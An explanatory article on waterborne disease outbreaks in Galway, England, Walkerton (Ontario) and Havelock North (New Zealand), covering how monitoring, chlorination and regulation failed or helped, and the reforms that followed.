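Laboratory staff in Galway noticed more cryptosporidiosis cases than usual from late February 2007, according to *The bug abroad* in The Irish Times. On 15 March the health service told 90,000 people in the city and county to boil their water. Ireland's Health Protection Surveillance Centre (HPSC) later reported 304 laboratory-confirmed cases. *Economic Assessment of the Waterborne Outbreak of Cryptosporidium hominis in Galway, 2007*, a study for the Irish environmental agency, gives 242. The two counts may cover different areas or periods. Most infections were with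 *C. hominis*, which points to human sewage, but investigators never found a single source.

The boil-water notice in Galway city lasted about five months. A utility can correct a bad coagulant dose in days, but Galway had to obtain treatment it did not have. HPSC records that the authorities lifted the notices in July and August, after closing the two older plants on the affected supplies and upgrading the two newer ones. Money may not have been the only obstacle. The Irish Times' *How the crisis unfolded since March* (2007) reports that the environment minister accused the council of never drawing down €21.5 million set aside for the waterworks, a claim that started a political row.

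More attentive operation would have helped less at Terryland than at North Battleford. Turbidity meters and alarms can show that a filter is performing worse than usual, but Terryland's treatment was inadequate even when it was performing as usual. The useful warning came from a risk assessment that Galway already had.

### Counting oocysts: the British rule and Pitsford

By 1998 the British expert group, now chaired by Professor Ian Bouchier, had reviewed 25 outbreaks linked to public supplies over ten years. Most coincided with a rise in turbidity, but the rise did not always exceed the legal limit. Regulations in 1999 therefore required continuous sampling for the parasite itself at treatment works that posed a significant risk, and limited oocysts in the water they supplied to an average of less than one in every 10 litres.

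"Continuous" referred only to how the sample was collected. The group had proposed passing 1,000 litres of treated water a day through a fine filter. A technician then washes the trapped material off the filter, separates out the oocysts with magnetic beads coated in antibodies, stains them and counts them under a microscope. The method catches oocysts that a small sample would miss, but the count is available only after people have drunk the water.

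Companies easily met the limit. Neira-Munoz reports in *Outbreak of waterborne cryptosporidiosis associated with low oocyst concentrations* that none of the 146,307 samples taken between 2000 and 2003 exceeded it, and most were below 0.02 oocysts per 10 litres. These results could mean that the rule pushed companies to improve their treatment, or that the limit was too loose to reveal much.

The Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Recommendations for the Management of Cryptosporidium in Water Supplies* (2025) explains that the government dropped the limit in 2007 because nobody could define a safe concentration. The expert group had believed that water would infect people only if it contained at least ten times more oocysts than the limit allowed, but the Milwaukee figures suggest that a lower concentration could. If each oocyst of *C. hominis* has a 7% chance of infecting someone, and 100,000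 people each drink a litre a day of water with one oocyst per 10 litres, about 700 would become infected every day. This assumes that every oocyst is alive, so it is a bad case rather than a typical one. But it explains why a company could not treat a passing result as proof of safety.

Instead of meeting the limit, companies must now assess the risks to each supply and keep adequate treatment running. They must still report any oocysts they find in treated water to the Inspectorate, which regulates drinking water in England and Wales (Foundation for Water Research's *Cryptosporidium in water supplies*).

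Some companies continued sampling. Anglian Water had started voluntarily at its Pitsford works in Northamptonshire in 2000, according to the US EPA's *A powerful cause-and-effect link* (2016). On the evening of 24 June 2008, the company found six oocysts on the 875th filter used to sample the treated water, the first filter to contain any. Early the next morning, it announced the finding and told customers to boil their water.

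A rabbit had got into a tank of water used to backwash the filters. Backwash water enters a filter from its clean side, so oocysts in it can leave with the next batch of filtered water even when the sand is working well. BBC News' *Water firm criticised over scare* (2008) reported that the Inspectorate blamed a failure of "basic water supply hygiene".

The Drinking Water Inspectorate (2026) reports 22 confirmed cases among about 258,000 people supplied. The treated water contained about 2 oocysts per 10 litres at the start and 17 at the peak. The boil-water notice ended on 4 July, after ten days, according to *Cryptosporidium outbreak in UK* (2008) on the blog Food Safety Chat.

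Sampling sped up the response. In the other four outbreaks, the authorities warned the public only after laboratories had found infected patients. It is unclear how much illness the early notice prevented. The parasite was *C. cuniculus*, a species found in rabbits that nobody in the United Kingdom had previously known to infect people, and it may be less infectious to humans than *C. hominis*. The number of cases is also uncertain. *The first recorded outbreak of cryptosporidiosis due to Cryptosporidium cuniculus* reports 23 cases linked to the incident by laboratory tests, but also evidence of 422 cases above the usual level. Some of that excess could come from doctors ordering more tests after the publicity.

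The sampling also did not prevent the rabbit from getting in. The 875 filters used over about eight years each covered three or four days on average, so contaminated water could have been flowing for some time before anyone examined the filter.

A boil-water notice based on oocyst counts can also impose a large burden for an uncertain benefit. In 2015 United Utilities found an unusual number of oocysts at its Franklaw works in north-west England and advised 712,000 people to boil their water, some for up to a month. Health officials identified no illness likely to have come from the supply. The notice may have prevented an outbreak, or the oocysts may have been dead or harmless to people. The company later pleaded guilty to supplying unfit water.

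### Contamination in the pipes: Brixham

The treatment works supplying Brixham, in Devon, appears to have operated properly. According to the Inspectorate's report, none of 27 samples of treated water from April and May 2024 contained oocysts, and turbidity readings were satisfactory. After treatment, the water went to a reservoir at Alston and was then pumped through a main under farmland to another reservoir at Hillhead.

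That main had air valves, which let air out as the pipe fills and let air in as it drains so that a vacuum doesn't crush the pipe. Every time the pumps stopped, the main could partly drain and suck in whatever surrounded the valves. On 15 May, South West Water found one valve buried in mud in a field where cattle and sheep had grazed. Its cover was missing, and staff heard suction as they dug it out. The manufacturer later found that an internal seal had torn.

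Genetic tests showed the same strain of *C. parvum* in soil near the valve, in the water supply and in patients. Investigators also found that a nearby farm had connected its private borehole to the mains. The sentencing judge considered both the valve and the farm's connection probable entry points. The evidence for the valve is much stronger, because samples from the borehole contained no oocysts.

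The UK Health Security Agency told the company about eight confirmed cases on the afternoon of 13 May. That evening, staff fitted a sampling filter at Hillhead. The next day, 126 customers called to report illness, but the company told people on its website to keep drinking the water because recent tests had been clear. As in Milwaukee, clear routine tests did not rule out *Cryptosporidium*. Oocysts were detected in the early hours of 15 May, and the company issued a boil-water notice to about 39,000 people later that morning.

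South West Water later argued that an earlier notice would have risked public confidence without evidence of a problem. By 14 May, however, it had both confirmed cases and well over a hundred calls from one area, and a precautionary notice would have been sensible. The extra day accounted for only a small part of the exposure, since the criminal charge covered water supplied from 31 March, more than six weeks before the notice.

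Laboratories confirmed 143 cases, of which 126 had the Brixham strain and 17 had no strain result. The court heard that 537 people were affected, according to Rayo's *South West Water fined £1.8m after admitting offences*. The company flushed the network, scrubbed the mains with ice slurry, and installed ultraviolet treatment and fine filters at Hillhead and at Boohay, the reservoir that Hillhead feeds. The last households could stop boiling their water on 12 July.

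An inspection might have found the damaged valve before it caused an outbreak, but South West Water could not prove that anyone had inspected it since 2011. In 2017, the Inspectorate's report on Franklaw had described a defective air valve in a grazed field where tests had found *Cryptosporidium*. In 2020, the Inspectorate told South West Water to start regular inspections. The company wrote a policy and sent the regulator a copy, but never put it into practice.

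South West Water pleaded guilty in March 2026 to supplying water unfit for human consumption. On 2 June, Exeter Magistrates' Court fined it £1,853,000, a record for a drinking water offence, according to the Drinking Water Inspectorate's *South West Water fined a record £1.853 million for drinking water failures* (2026). Totnes Today's *A serious failure* reported that the judge called the case a "systemic failure of governance".

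Between 2005 and 2022, companies reported 168 events involving *Cryptosporidium* to the Inspectorate. Its 2025 review attributes 24% of them to treatment too weak for the source water, 22% to faulty equipment or structures, and 20% to poor procedures or training. Contamination and breaches by vermin caused only 6%, but these were especially likely to become serious.

The review recommends a standard approach to deciding what level of *Cryptosporidium* is acceptable. Water company representatives consulted for the review asked whether a new limit should apply only at the treatment works or also at customers' taps. The old limit applied at the works, where Brixham's water was clean. It might not have helped even if it had applied at the tap, because the two samples that led to the boil-water notice contained 0.14 and 0.32 oocysts per 10 litres, and both would have passed.

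## Chlorination: Walkerton, 2000

In May 2000, bacteria got into the water of Walkerton, Ontario. Chlorine normally kills these bacteria within minutes, though it could do little against the parasite in the earlier outbreaks. The bacteria were mainly *Campylobacter jejuni* and *E. coli* O157:H7, a strain that cattle carry and that can cause kidney failure, especially in young children. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill in a town of 4,800, according to the *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (2002) by Dennis O'Connor, the judge who led Ontario's public inquiry into the outbreak.

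### How the storm used up the chlorine

Walkerton's public utilities commission pumped the town's water from three wells and treated it only with chlorine. Wells 6 and 7 were more than 70 metres deep. Well 5 drew all its water from about 5 to 8 metres below the surface, according to the Walkerton Inquiry's *The Physical Causes of the Contamination*. Rain often takes years to filter down to a secure aquifer, and bacteria from the surface die or get trapped on the way. But at Well 5, only about 2.5 metres of soil covered badly cracked limestone, and water that reached the cracks could get to the well quickly. After the outbreak, consultants put dye into the ground near a spring beside the well and ran the pump. The dye came out of the well within 77 minutes.

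On 22 April 2000, a farmer spread 70 tons of cattle manure on a field that came within 81 metres of the well. He worked it into the soil within a day, as the province's agriculture ministry recommended, and O'Connor did not blame him. *E. coli* O157:H7 can survive for months in soil like this. About 134 mm of rain then fell between 8 and 12 May, an amount expected in May about once in 60 years. Nearly half of it fell on the evening of 12 May. The rain washed bacteria and organic matter down through the cracked rock into the well. Floodwater may also have run over the ground into the well, but the inquiry thought this less likely.

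Strong evidence links the manure to the outbreak. Laboratories confirmed *E. coli* O157:H7 in 174 patients, and 94% of these infections matched strains from the farm's cattle and manure. When consultants ran Well 5's pump for 32 hours in August, *E. coli* rose from fewer than 10 to 900 per 100 mL in a test well between the farm and Well 5, and from less than 1 to 20 per 100 mL in Well 5 itself.

A small pump at Well 5 injected diluted bleach at a set rate. Ontario's guideline called for a chlorine residual of at least 0.5 mg/L after 15 minutes, which gives a CT of 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 mg·min/L. That is far too little for *Giardia*, but O'Connor concluded that it would have killed well over 99% of these bacteria. Staff routinely used less chlorine than the guideline required. One engineer calculated an average dose of 0.44 mg/L from the chlorine used between January and April. Another estimated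 that, with bleach that dilute, the pump could deliver at most about 0.4 mg/L. At either dose, the residual could not have reached 0.5 mg/L, even in perfectly clean water.

Nobody measured the chlorine demand that May, so the table uses assumed demands of 0.2 mg/L on an ordinary day and 1.0 mg/L after the storm to show what happens to a fixed dose.

| | Dose (mg/L) | Demand (mg/L) | Residual (mg/L) | CT over 15 minutes (mg·min/L) |
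|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline met, ordinary day | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Walkerton's dose, ordinary day | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Guideline dose left unchanged after the storm | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 | about 0 |
| Walkerton's dose after the storm | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | about 0 |

Chlorine kills some bacteria before it runs out, so the CT after the storm is slightly above zero, but this provides almost no disinfection. In this example, even a utility that followed the guideline on ordinary days would have lost its residual if it had left the dose unchanged. O'Connor thought it very likely that the real contamination was heavy enough to use up that residual.

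To restore the residual in the example, staff would have had to raise the chlorine dose to 1.5 mg/L. They could not have done this by running the pump faster, because with diluted bleach it could deliver only about 0.4 mg/L. An automatic controller that adjusted only the pump speed would have had the same limit. With undiluted bleach, the pump could have delivered up to 2.3 mg/L, but staff would first have had to discover that the residual was gone.

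The water probably got little more disinfection on its way to people's taps. Iron pipes and the bacterial film inside them also used up chlorine, and the inquiry concluded that the chlorine residual in the mains was probably very low even under normal conditions.

### From the rain to the boil-water notice

Well 5 was the town's main source from 9 to 15 May. It stopped pumping at 10:45 pm on 12 May, during the storm, and started again the next afternoon. Nobody has explained why it stopped or restarted. Contaminated water probably began reaching residents on 12 May or shortly afterwards.

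On 13 May the commission's foreman, Frank Koebel, visited the well and wrote a chlorine residual of 0.75 mg/L on the daily sheet without measuring it. The sheet shows the same figure for all nine days the well ran in the first half of May. That figure was higher than the chlorine dose, so it could not have been true. The commission's meter was also precise enough that nine identical readings in a row were not credible. Staff had been inventing readings for more than 20 years, nearly always writing 0.5 or 0.75, according to the Walkerton Inquiry's *The Role of the Public Utilities Commission Operators*. They measured the residual about once a week.

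Frank's brother Stan Koebel, the general manager, returned to work on 15 May after a trip and turned on Well 7. He soon learned that it had no chlorinator. Staff had removed the old one on 3 May, and the replacement had been in storage since December 1998. Well 7 had already supplied the town with unchlorinated water from 3 to 9 May, and he let it do so again until 19 May. Tests later found no *E. coli* in Well 7. Well 5 shut off early in the afternoon of 15 May, after sending contaminated water into the mains for up to three days.

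That morning, an employee had collected some of the weekly samples for laboratory testing. He labelled the bottles as coming from Well 7 and an address in town, but he had most likely filled them at the commission's workshop, just downstream of Well 5. Staff often did this to save time. On 17 May the laboratory phoned Stan Koebel to say that several samples contained *E. coli*, and faxed the results the same day. The sample labelled as treated water from Well 7 contained at least 200 *E. coli* per 100 mL.

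The false label identified the wrong well and may have misled Koebel too. On 20 May, while trying to clean the system, he turned Well 5 back on. Its raw water was probably still contaminated. That afternoon, the chlorine residual at a local school fell from 0.23 to 0.19 mg/L, according to the Walkerton Inquiry's *The Events in Walkerton in May 2000*.

The laboratory had sent the results only to the commission. On 18 May, a hospital admitted two Walkerton children, who both developed bloody diarrhoea, and about 20 pupils were absent from their school. The commission told residents who phoned that the water was safe. The next day, a children's doctor alerted the local health unit, and its staff phoned Koebel twice. He said he thought the water was "okay" and did not mention the test results or the missing chlorinator.

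O'Connor concluded that Koebel was trying to hide that Well 7 had run without chlorination, although this had not caused the outbreak. Koebel knew that people were ill but probably did not realise that they could die. That weekend he drank from a fire hydrant and filled his daughter's swimming pool with town water.

On the evening of 19 May, Koebel began flushing the mains and adding more chlorine. His assurances became more convincing because he could now report real chlorine residuals of 0.1 to 0.4 mg/L. A health official took these to mean that there were no bacteria in the water. The health unit sent an inspector to check the residual at five places, but his swimming-pool test kit could not detect chlorine below 0.5 mg/L. He found none, which neither confirmed nor contradicted what Koebel had said.

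Officials had other reasons to doubt that the water was to blame. *E. coli* O157:H7 usually spreads through food, and they knew of no outbreak from a treated water supply in North America. On 20 May, a commission employee on sick leave anonymously phoned the environment ministry's emergency line to say that water samples had failed. When ministry staff contacted Koebel, he led them to believe that the only recent failures came from a construction project.

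The health unit told residents to boil their water at 1:30 pm on 21 May, after a hospital laboratory had confirmed the strain in a patient. The unit still had not seen the 17 May results. It relied mainly on local radio to spread the warning, and only 44% of people in a later survey had known about the warning that day. The first person died on 22 May.

Frank Koebel then rewrote the May sheet for Well 7 on his brother's instructions. The new version showed no well running from 3 to 9 May, which was impossible because the town could store at most two days' supply. Investigators worked out what had really happened from the SCADA system, which automatically recorded when the pumps ran and how much water they delivered. These records had some gaps for Well 6 but were otherwise consistent.

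Walkerton's SCADA system had no instrument to measure the chlorine residual. The utility had good records of how much water it pumped, but its disinfection records were mostly invented and would also cause errors in any model trained on them. *Using SCADA for Realtime Water Disinfection* (Nasby, 2012) describes another utility that later programmed its SCADA system to calculate CT continuously, replacing a spreadsheet that operators had filled in by hand.

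### What would have prevented or reduced the outbreak

O'Connor found that continuous chlorine residual and turbidity monitors at Well 5 would have prevented the outbreak. He assumed they would have had an alarm and, in all probability, an automatic shut-off, because nobody staffed the well around the clock. Well 7 alone could supply more water than the town needed, so the town could have managed without Well 5. The turbidity monitor would have been a precaution in case particles shielded the bacteria from the chlorine and the residual did not fall. O'Connor thought this was very unlikely in May 2000, and residents had not reported cloudy water.

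O'Connor rejected the objection that staff who had ignored the rules for 20 years might also have ignored an alarm or restarted the pump, at least for operators trained to understand the monitors. He added that if the ministry had any doubts, it could have required an automatic shut-off or another fail-safe. The unexplained restart of Well 5 on 13 May leaves some room for doubt, so his finding is most convincing for a shut-off that staff could not easily override.

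The monitoring equipment was inexpensive. A turbidity monitor cost about $8,000. In 1997 the commission set aside $6,000 for a chlorine monitor but never bought one. It had planned to install the monitor at Well 7, the safest of the three wells.

O'Connor found that measuring the chlorine residual by hand every day would very likely have made the outbreak much smaller, though it would not have prevented it. Staff would probably have discovered the problem within 24 to 48 hours. According to the daily sheet, Frank Koebel checked Well 5 at 4:10 pm on 13 May. The well then pumped for another 45 hours.

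If Stan Koebel had told the health unit on 19 May about either the test results or Well 7, officials would have issued the boil-water notice that day. O'Connor estimated that this would have prevented 300 to 400 illnesses, or about 13% to 17% of the total, but probably none of the deaths. A notice on 18 May might have prevented 400 to 500 illnesses and possibly one death. Most people were exposed between 13 and 16 May, before the laboratory had any results, so prompt and honest reporting would not have prevented their exposure.

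### Why nobody had required monitors

The Ontario government argued at the inquiry that Stan Koebel was the sole cause of the outbreak. O'Connor rejected this completely, according to the Walkerton Inquiry's *The Role of the Ministry of the Environment*. Only continuous monitors could have fully prevented the outbreak, and the environment ministry was responsible for requiring them. The operators did not know enough to recognise that Well 5 needed them.

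The ministry had been warned about the well before it opened. In 1978, consulting engineers test-pumped it for three days, and faecal bacteria appeared in the water within 24 hours. The engineers recommended controlling land use around the well. At a meeting that November, the ministry and the commission agreed that staff would maintain a chlorine residual of 0.5 mg/L and measure it daily. But the ministry's formal approval, issued in January 1979, contained no operating conditions.

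Ministry inspectors soon found more signs that surface water was getting into the well. The raw water contained up to 230 faecal coliforms per 100 mL, and its turbidity reached 3.5 NTU. The ministry did no further inspections in the 1980s, and the early warnings were forgotten.

In 1994, Ontario's drinking water guidelines began calling for continuous monitoring at wells influenced by surface water. The ministry had no programme for checking which existing wells this applied to. Its files contained enough evidence to identify Well 5 as one of them, or at least to justify an investigation.

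The ministry inspected Walkerton's system in 1991, 1995 and 1998, each time with advance notice. Its inspectors took nine chlorine residual readings of treated water, all below 0.5 mg/L, with an average of 0.27 mg/L. The daily sheets showed 0.5 or 0.75 almost every day, but the ministry had not told inspectors to review these records thoroughly. A similar discrepancy had appeared in 1979, when an inspector measured 0.3 mg/L but the sheet showed 0.5.

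In its 1998 inspection report, the ministry told the commission to maintain the required chlorine residual. Stan Koebel promised to do so, and the commissioners who oversaw him accepted his word. The ministry did not inspect again in the 27 months before the outbreak, and in January 1999 it wrote to thank him for a "noticeable improvement". Koebel later testified that the commission would have complied with a legally binding order. That claim is easy to make in hindsight, but the ministry never issued such an order, and its repeated reminders had achieved little.

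Both Koebel brothers held operator's licences based on experience, without having taken a course or an exam. Ontario required 40 hours of training a year, but Stan Koebel counted a marketing course towards this. Neither brother knew that *E. coli* in treated water meant it was unsafe. Some residents complained about the taste of chlorine, and the brothers, who often drank water straight from the wells, believed the water did not need it. This belief helps to explain why staff added too little chlorine and saw no point in measuring it. O'Connor thought proper training would have made these practices less likely but could not say it would have stopped them.

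By 1998–99, cuts had reduced the ministry's budget by more than $200 million and its workforce by more than 750 people, or over 30%. O'Connor found that the cuts made the ministry less likely to discover the problems at Walkerton, but he did not conclude that it would have found them with more money. The failure to set conditions for Well 5 dated from 1979, long before the cuts.

The link between the cuts and the late warning is clearer. Ontario's government laboratories stopped routine testing for towns in 1996 to save money, so most towns turned to private laboratories. Under a provincial guideline, laboratories were supposed to report unsafe results to the ministry, which would then tell local health officials. The guideline was not legally binding, and the laboratory Walkerton used did not know about it. In 1997, the health minister asked the environment minister for a change in the law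 or assurances that results would be reported, but the environment minister declined to propose legislation.

O'Connor concluded that the laboratory would have obeyed a legal duty to notify health officials, who would then have issued the notice by 19 May at the latest. This would have prevented the same 300 to 400 illnesses as an honest answer from Koebel, so the two estimates should not be added.

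### What Ontario changed

After the outbreak, Ontario legally required laboratories to report unsafe results directly to both the ministry and the local medical officer of health. The first part of O'Connor's report recommended continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors at all wells directly influenced by surface water (Walkerton Inquiry). It also called for a better information system, so that inspectors could still find warnings like those from 1978. An early government progress list, *Part One Recommendations*, described that system as under way and said that criteria for identifying vulnerable wells were in place before the report came out.

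The government received the second part of the report in May 2002, according to *Part Two of Walkerton drinking water report released* (Dale, 2002). It contained 93 recommendations for the whole province, according to a CUPE summary. Recommendation 36 called for all water providers to monitor turbidity, disinfectant residual and pressure continuously at the treatment plant. It also called for alarms that would sound immediately if a reading broke a regulatory limit, with automatic shut-off "where needed", as quoted in Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Walkerton Inquiry Commission advocates watershed protection planning*.

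The magazine reported that the government at first wanted more studies and consultation. Ontario passed a Safe Drinking Water Act later that year.

The words "where needed" leave utilities with a difficult decision. Walkerton could have shut down Well 5 safely because it had other wells. A town with only one source would soon run out of water for toilets and firefighting if that source were shut off, so it needs stored water or a backup supply before it can rely on automatic shut-off.

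## Untreated groundwater: Havelock North, 2016

Unlike Walkerton, where staff added too little chlorine to water from a vulnerable well, the supplier in Havelock North, a town of about 14,000 people in Hawke's Bay, New Zealand, normally added none, which the national standards allowed. In August 2016, *Campylobacter* from sheep got into the town's water and made an estimated 5,500 people ill (Government Inquiry into Havelock North Drinking Water, *Report of the Havelock North Drinking Water Inquiry*, vol. 1, 2017).

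### What made a bore "secure"

Hastings District Council supplied the town from bores, or drilled wells, on Brookvale Road. It believed the aquifer beneath them was confined, meaning a layer of clay or silt sealed it off from the surface. Under the standards, a supplier could leave groundwater untreated if the bore counted as secure. This required evidence that the water was old, that the top of the bore was properly sealed, and that samples contained no *E. coli*.

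Because bacteria die off underground, the standards allowed no more than 0.005% of a secure bore's water to be less than a year old. GNS, a government earth science institute, tested the council's water in 2001 and 2011 and found that it passed. The 2011 sample, from Brookvale Road, had an average age of 49 years. A small amount of recent water can carry live bacteria yet hardly change the average, and GNS later said that the same sample would have failed under its newer method. In May 2016, GNS sampled bore 1, one of the two bores later involved in the outbreak. The water's average age was 4.3 years, and the youngest water was about five weeks old. GNS did not report this until August 2016 at the earliest.

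The evidence on the condition of the seals was also poor. Drinking water assessors, the health officials who checked the council's compliance, began asking for a report on bore security in 2010. They received a draft in August 2014 and the final version two years later. MWH, the consultants who wrote it, noted debris in the underground chambers that housed bores 1 and 2 but did not mention the seals where the power cables entered, the most likely place for a leak.

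The third requirement involved little testing. A secure bore needed one *E. coli* sample a month. After a year with no detections, it needed only one a quarter, and samples could be up to 135 days apart.

The aquifer was at best partly confined. Near the bores, only two to three metres of clay and silt covered the water-bearing gravel, and a stream had cut through this layer in places. After the outbreak, an investigator found at least 12 insecure bores nearby, each a possible route for surface water into the aquifer.

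### From the paddock to the tap

The council had turned off bores 1 and 2 on 10 July for pipe repairs, and Havelock North used water from Hastings until the bores restarted on 3 August. A storm on 5 and 6 August dropped about 125 mm of rain, and runoff carried sheep droppings into a pond in the Mangateretere Stream, about 90 metres from bore 1.

Groundwater normally rises into the stream there through springs. But pumping lowers the pressure around a bore, which can draw water from the pond into the gravel. The gravel contains channels that carry water quickly. The contaminated water probably reached bore 1 through its screens, the openings that let groundwater in.

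Four experts, two working for the district council and two for the regional council, agreed on a probability of 78% for this route, 20% for floodwater entering through loose cable seals, and 2% for water running down the outside of the bore. These figures are judgements, but the experts' agreement makes them somewhat more credible because the two councils had been blaming different routes. The regional council had prosecuted the district council over the seals, but dropped the case in December 2016 after reportedly spending $450,000 on the investigation. The district council paid two fines of $500.

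The evidence that sheep were the source is stronger. Scientists compared the genetic types of *Campylobacter* from 198 patients and assigned 166 of them to groups associated with the outbreak. Many matched bacteria from sheep droppings in the neighbouring paddocks and from the bores. The farmers had needed no special permission to graze sheep there. The standards required animals to stay at least five metres from a bore head. The council had not ensured this, but a fence at that distance would not have prevented contamination through a pond 90 metres away.

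### The week before the warning

| August 2016 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5–6 | The storm contaminates the pond and probably the aquifer |
| 9 | The council samples one site in the town, and the result is clear |
| 10 | A water carrier fills a tanker from the town supply and has the water tested |
| 11, 10:00 am | Health officials learn that the tanker sample contained *E. coli* |
| 11 | Two homes for the elderly report outbreaks of gastroenteritis |
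| 12, 5:50 am | The hospital reports a rise in diarrhoea and vomiting overnight |
| 12, 9:37 am | The council reports *E. coli* in a tap sample taken on 11 August |
| 12, 2:00 pm | Health and council staff meet, and the council decides to chlorinate |
| 12, 5:00 pm | Chlorination begins, and chlorinated water fills the network by midnight |
| 12, 6:40 pm | The authorities tell the public to boil their water |
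| 13 | Results show *E. coli* at all eight sites sampled the previous day |

Residents had probably been drinking contaminated water for most of a week before anyone treated it. Routine sampling was falsely reassuring on 9 August and again on 11 August, when a sample from bore 1 was clear. The next day, the same bore had 16 *E. coli* per 100 mL. The tanker result was the earliest sign of trouble, 31 hours before chlorination began. The tanker itself might have been dirty, but two homes for the elderly reported outbreaks the same day.

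At noon on 12 August, an assessor phoned the council and recommended chlorination. She noted that the council was waiting for bacterial counts, due the next day, before deciding. The employee she spoke to later said he had only been describing the usual process. The council normally kept a 24-hour supply of chlorine but did not have one that day, so its contractors had to buy some on the way.

Chlorine was the right treatment for *Campylobacter*, but nobody had yet ruled out *Cryptosporidium*, which chlorine would not kill. The inquiry therefore thought that those at the 2 pm meeting should have considered a boil-water notice. An earlier notice could have made the six o'clock news. The notice instead went out on a Friday evening, mainly through the media and Facebook, and at least 10 of the town's 22 cafés and restaurants stayed open that night. The council had a list of customers to contact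 about chlorination, including goldfish owners, but it didn't tell them to boil their water.

Hastings District Council had no emergency plan for contaminated water and no draft boil-water notice, although it had recognised the need for better planning since at least 2008. The employee who wrote the notice had never written one before, and "urged" residents to boil their water instead of instructing them to. On the evening the notice was issued, nobody thought to call the boarding schools, even though two had already reported illness.

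### Illnesses and deaths

Doctors and laboratories notified the health board of more than 1,000 cases, and the board estimated that about 5,500 people, nearly 40% of the town, had been ill. It recorded 45 people in hospital. About a third of those who fell ill had a relapse, and 4% still had symptoms in late September.

Accounts of the outbreak give either three or four deaths. The first volume of the inquiry's report, from May 2017, counts three people who had confirmed infections when they died. All three had other medical conditions, so the volume says only that the outbreak possibly contributed to their deaths. In October 2017, the health board told the inquiry about a fourth death that was probably linked to the outbreak. That patient had tested negative because they were taking antibiotics, according to the second volume of the Government Inquiry into Havelock North Drinking Water's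 *Report of the Havelock North Drinking Water Inquiry* (2017). Four is therefore the better figure for deaths linked to the outbreak, but not for deaths caused by it alone.

### What the councils and assessors already knew

Havelock North had a very similar outbreak in 1998. Health authorities estimated that at least 80 people caught *Campylobacter* after heavy rain, and tests found the bacteria in bore 2. A consultant, Stu Clark, thought floodwater containing sheep faeces might have entered through a loose cable seal. He also doubted that the aquifer was confined and recommended testing it. The council raised the chamber walls and fitted flood alarms, but the inquiry found no adequate investigation of the aquifer.

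By 2016, neither of the council's two senior water managers knew about the 1998 outbreak. The assessors had described it in several reports to one of them, the water supply manager. He told the inquiry that some of their letters had piled up unread in his in-tray. Even if he had read them, he might have learned mainly about leaks at the bore head, which the assessors' accounts concentrated on. That lesson would have been less useful in 2016, when the contamination probably came through the aquifer.

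More recent warnings did point to the aquifer. In 2014 a researcher preparing the national water quality report noticed that Havelock North had, on average, the highest rate of positive *E. coli* results of any large supply in the country. He asked an assessor about it, and she passed the question on to a council employee, but neither of them took it further. The council usually blamed such results on backflow, in which dirty water is sucked into the pipes from a customer's property. It would chlorinate the water until three tests came back clear. This met the standards, but in several cases the council never found the cause.

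In October 2015, tests found high levels of *E. coli* in bore 3. The district council shut it down and switched to bore 1, which drew from the same aquifer. Two months later, the regional council found *E. coli* in a test bore 230 metres from bore 3 and told the district council on Christmas Eve. The district council hired consultants, but they had not reported by the time of the outbreak. These two results were the clearest missed warning, because backflow in the town's pipes could not have caused the bacteria in a separate test bore.

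The regional council was responsible for protecting the aquifer, and the district council for supplying safe water from it, but they barely worked together. In July 2013 the district council was taking action over unauthorised earthworks at a mushroom farm beside bore 3. That month, the regional council gave the farm permission to spread effluent from up to 80 cows. Neither council knew about the other's action. In its 2015 risk assessment, the district council rated the presence of farm animals near its water sources as "almost certain" and the consequences as "insignificant".

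The assessors saw many of these weaknesses but did not insist that the council fix them. In 2014 they found that the council's safety plan referred to a procedure for contaminated water that did not exist. They set a deadline of 31 October, then accepted 31 December, and received the document on 19 January 2015. They told the inquiry that there were too few of them and that they had too little power. This was a fair point, since the law let them report breaches but not enforce the rules themselves. The inquiry still thought they should have been much firmer.

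The inquiry concluded that none of these failings directly caused the outbreak, though the outcome might have been different without them. This makes sense for the cable seals, because even a perfect seal would not have stopped water arriving through the gravel. It makes less sense for the aquifer, because if either council had properly investigated the doubts raised in 1998 or 2015, it would have had good reason to start chlorinating before August 2016.

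### The case for treating every supply

The inquiry's second volume, published in December 2017, found similar problems across New Zealand. Experts estimated that drinking water caused between 18,000 and 100,000 scattered cases of illness a year, a wide range because so little had been measured. Tests in 2016–17 gave firmer evidence that secure status was unreliable. They found *E. coli* in six piped supplies, serving 12,000 people, whose sources all counted as secure.

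The inquiry recommended urgently abolishing secure status and requiring treatment for all piped supplies, including a residual disinfectant in the pipes. It accepted that a supplier might be able to show a source was safe at a given moment, but an earthquake, nearby digging or unusual weather could change that without anyone noticing. Clean groundwater could also become contaminated in old pipes and reservoirs, where a chlorine residual offers some protection and a sudden drop in it gives an early warning.

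Christchurch City Council did not want to chlorinate its water except in an emergency. It accepted that leaving the water unchlorinated was riskier but said it could reduce the risk by testing more often. The expert witnesses unanimously rejected this argument because *E. coli* results come too late, and Havelock North's experience supports their view.

Other objectors disliked the taste of chlorine or thought communities should decide for themselves. According to the inquiry, people who normally drink untreated water often taste chlorine only after contamination, when the dose is unusually high, and a well-run system causes little or no problem with taste. The inquiry answered the argument about choice by comparing treatment to seat belts. The case for water treatment is stronger, because a seat belt mainly protects the person wearing it, whereas a town that votes against treatment also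 decides for its babies and sick residents.

The inquiry examined cost less thoroughly. It heard that chlorination was relatively cheap and received no evidence that treatment was unaffordable, but it did not compare the cost of treatment with the cost of illness. It suggested that small suppliers could merge into larger organisations. It would have exempted only suppliers that could prove their water would stay safe, and it expected exemptions to be rare.

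Treatment also creates new ways for monitoring to go wrong. After the outbreak, the council chlorinated both Havelock North and Hastings. A laboratory with little experience of chlorinated water then used sample bottles that lacked the chemical needed to neutralise chlorine. Without it, chlorine can keep killing bacteria in the bottle and make the water look cleaner than it was when sampled. The council had to discard 1,318 results covering more than four months.

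When bore 3 reopened in March 2017, its water was filtered, treated with ultraviolet light and chlorinated. Instruments monitored the plant continuously, and the supply stopped if treatment went outside its limits. The council could rely on this shut-off because much of the town's water now came from Hastings.

### The new regulator and the dispute over chlorine

The inquiry also called for a dedicated drinking water regulator. Parliament created one, Taumata Arowai, in 2020. It took over from the Ministry of Health in November 2021, when the Water Services Act 2021 came into force. The Act requires piped supplies to contain a residual disinfectant unless the regulator grants an exemption, much as the inquiry had proposed. It originally applied to every supplier except homes that supplied only themselves, so it covered even a few households sharing a bore.

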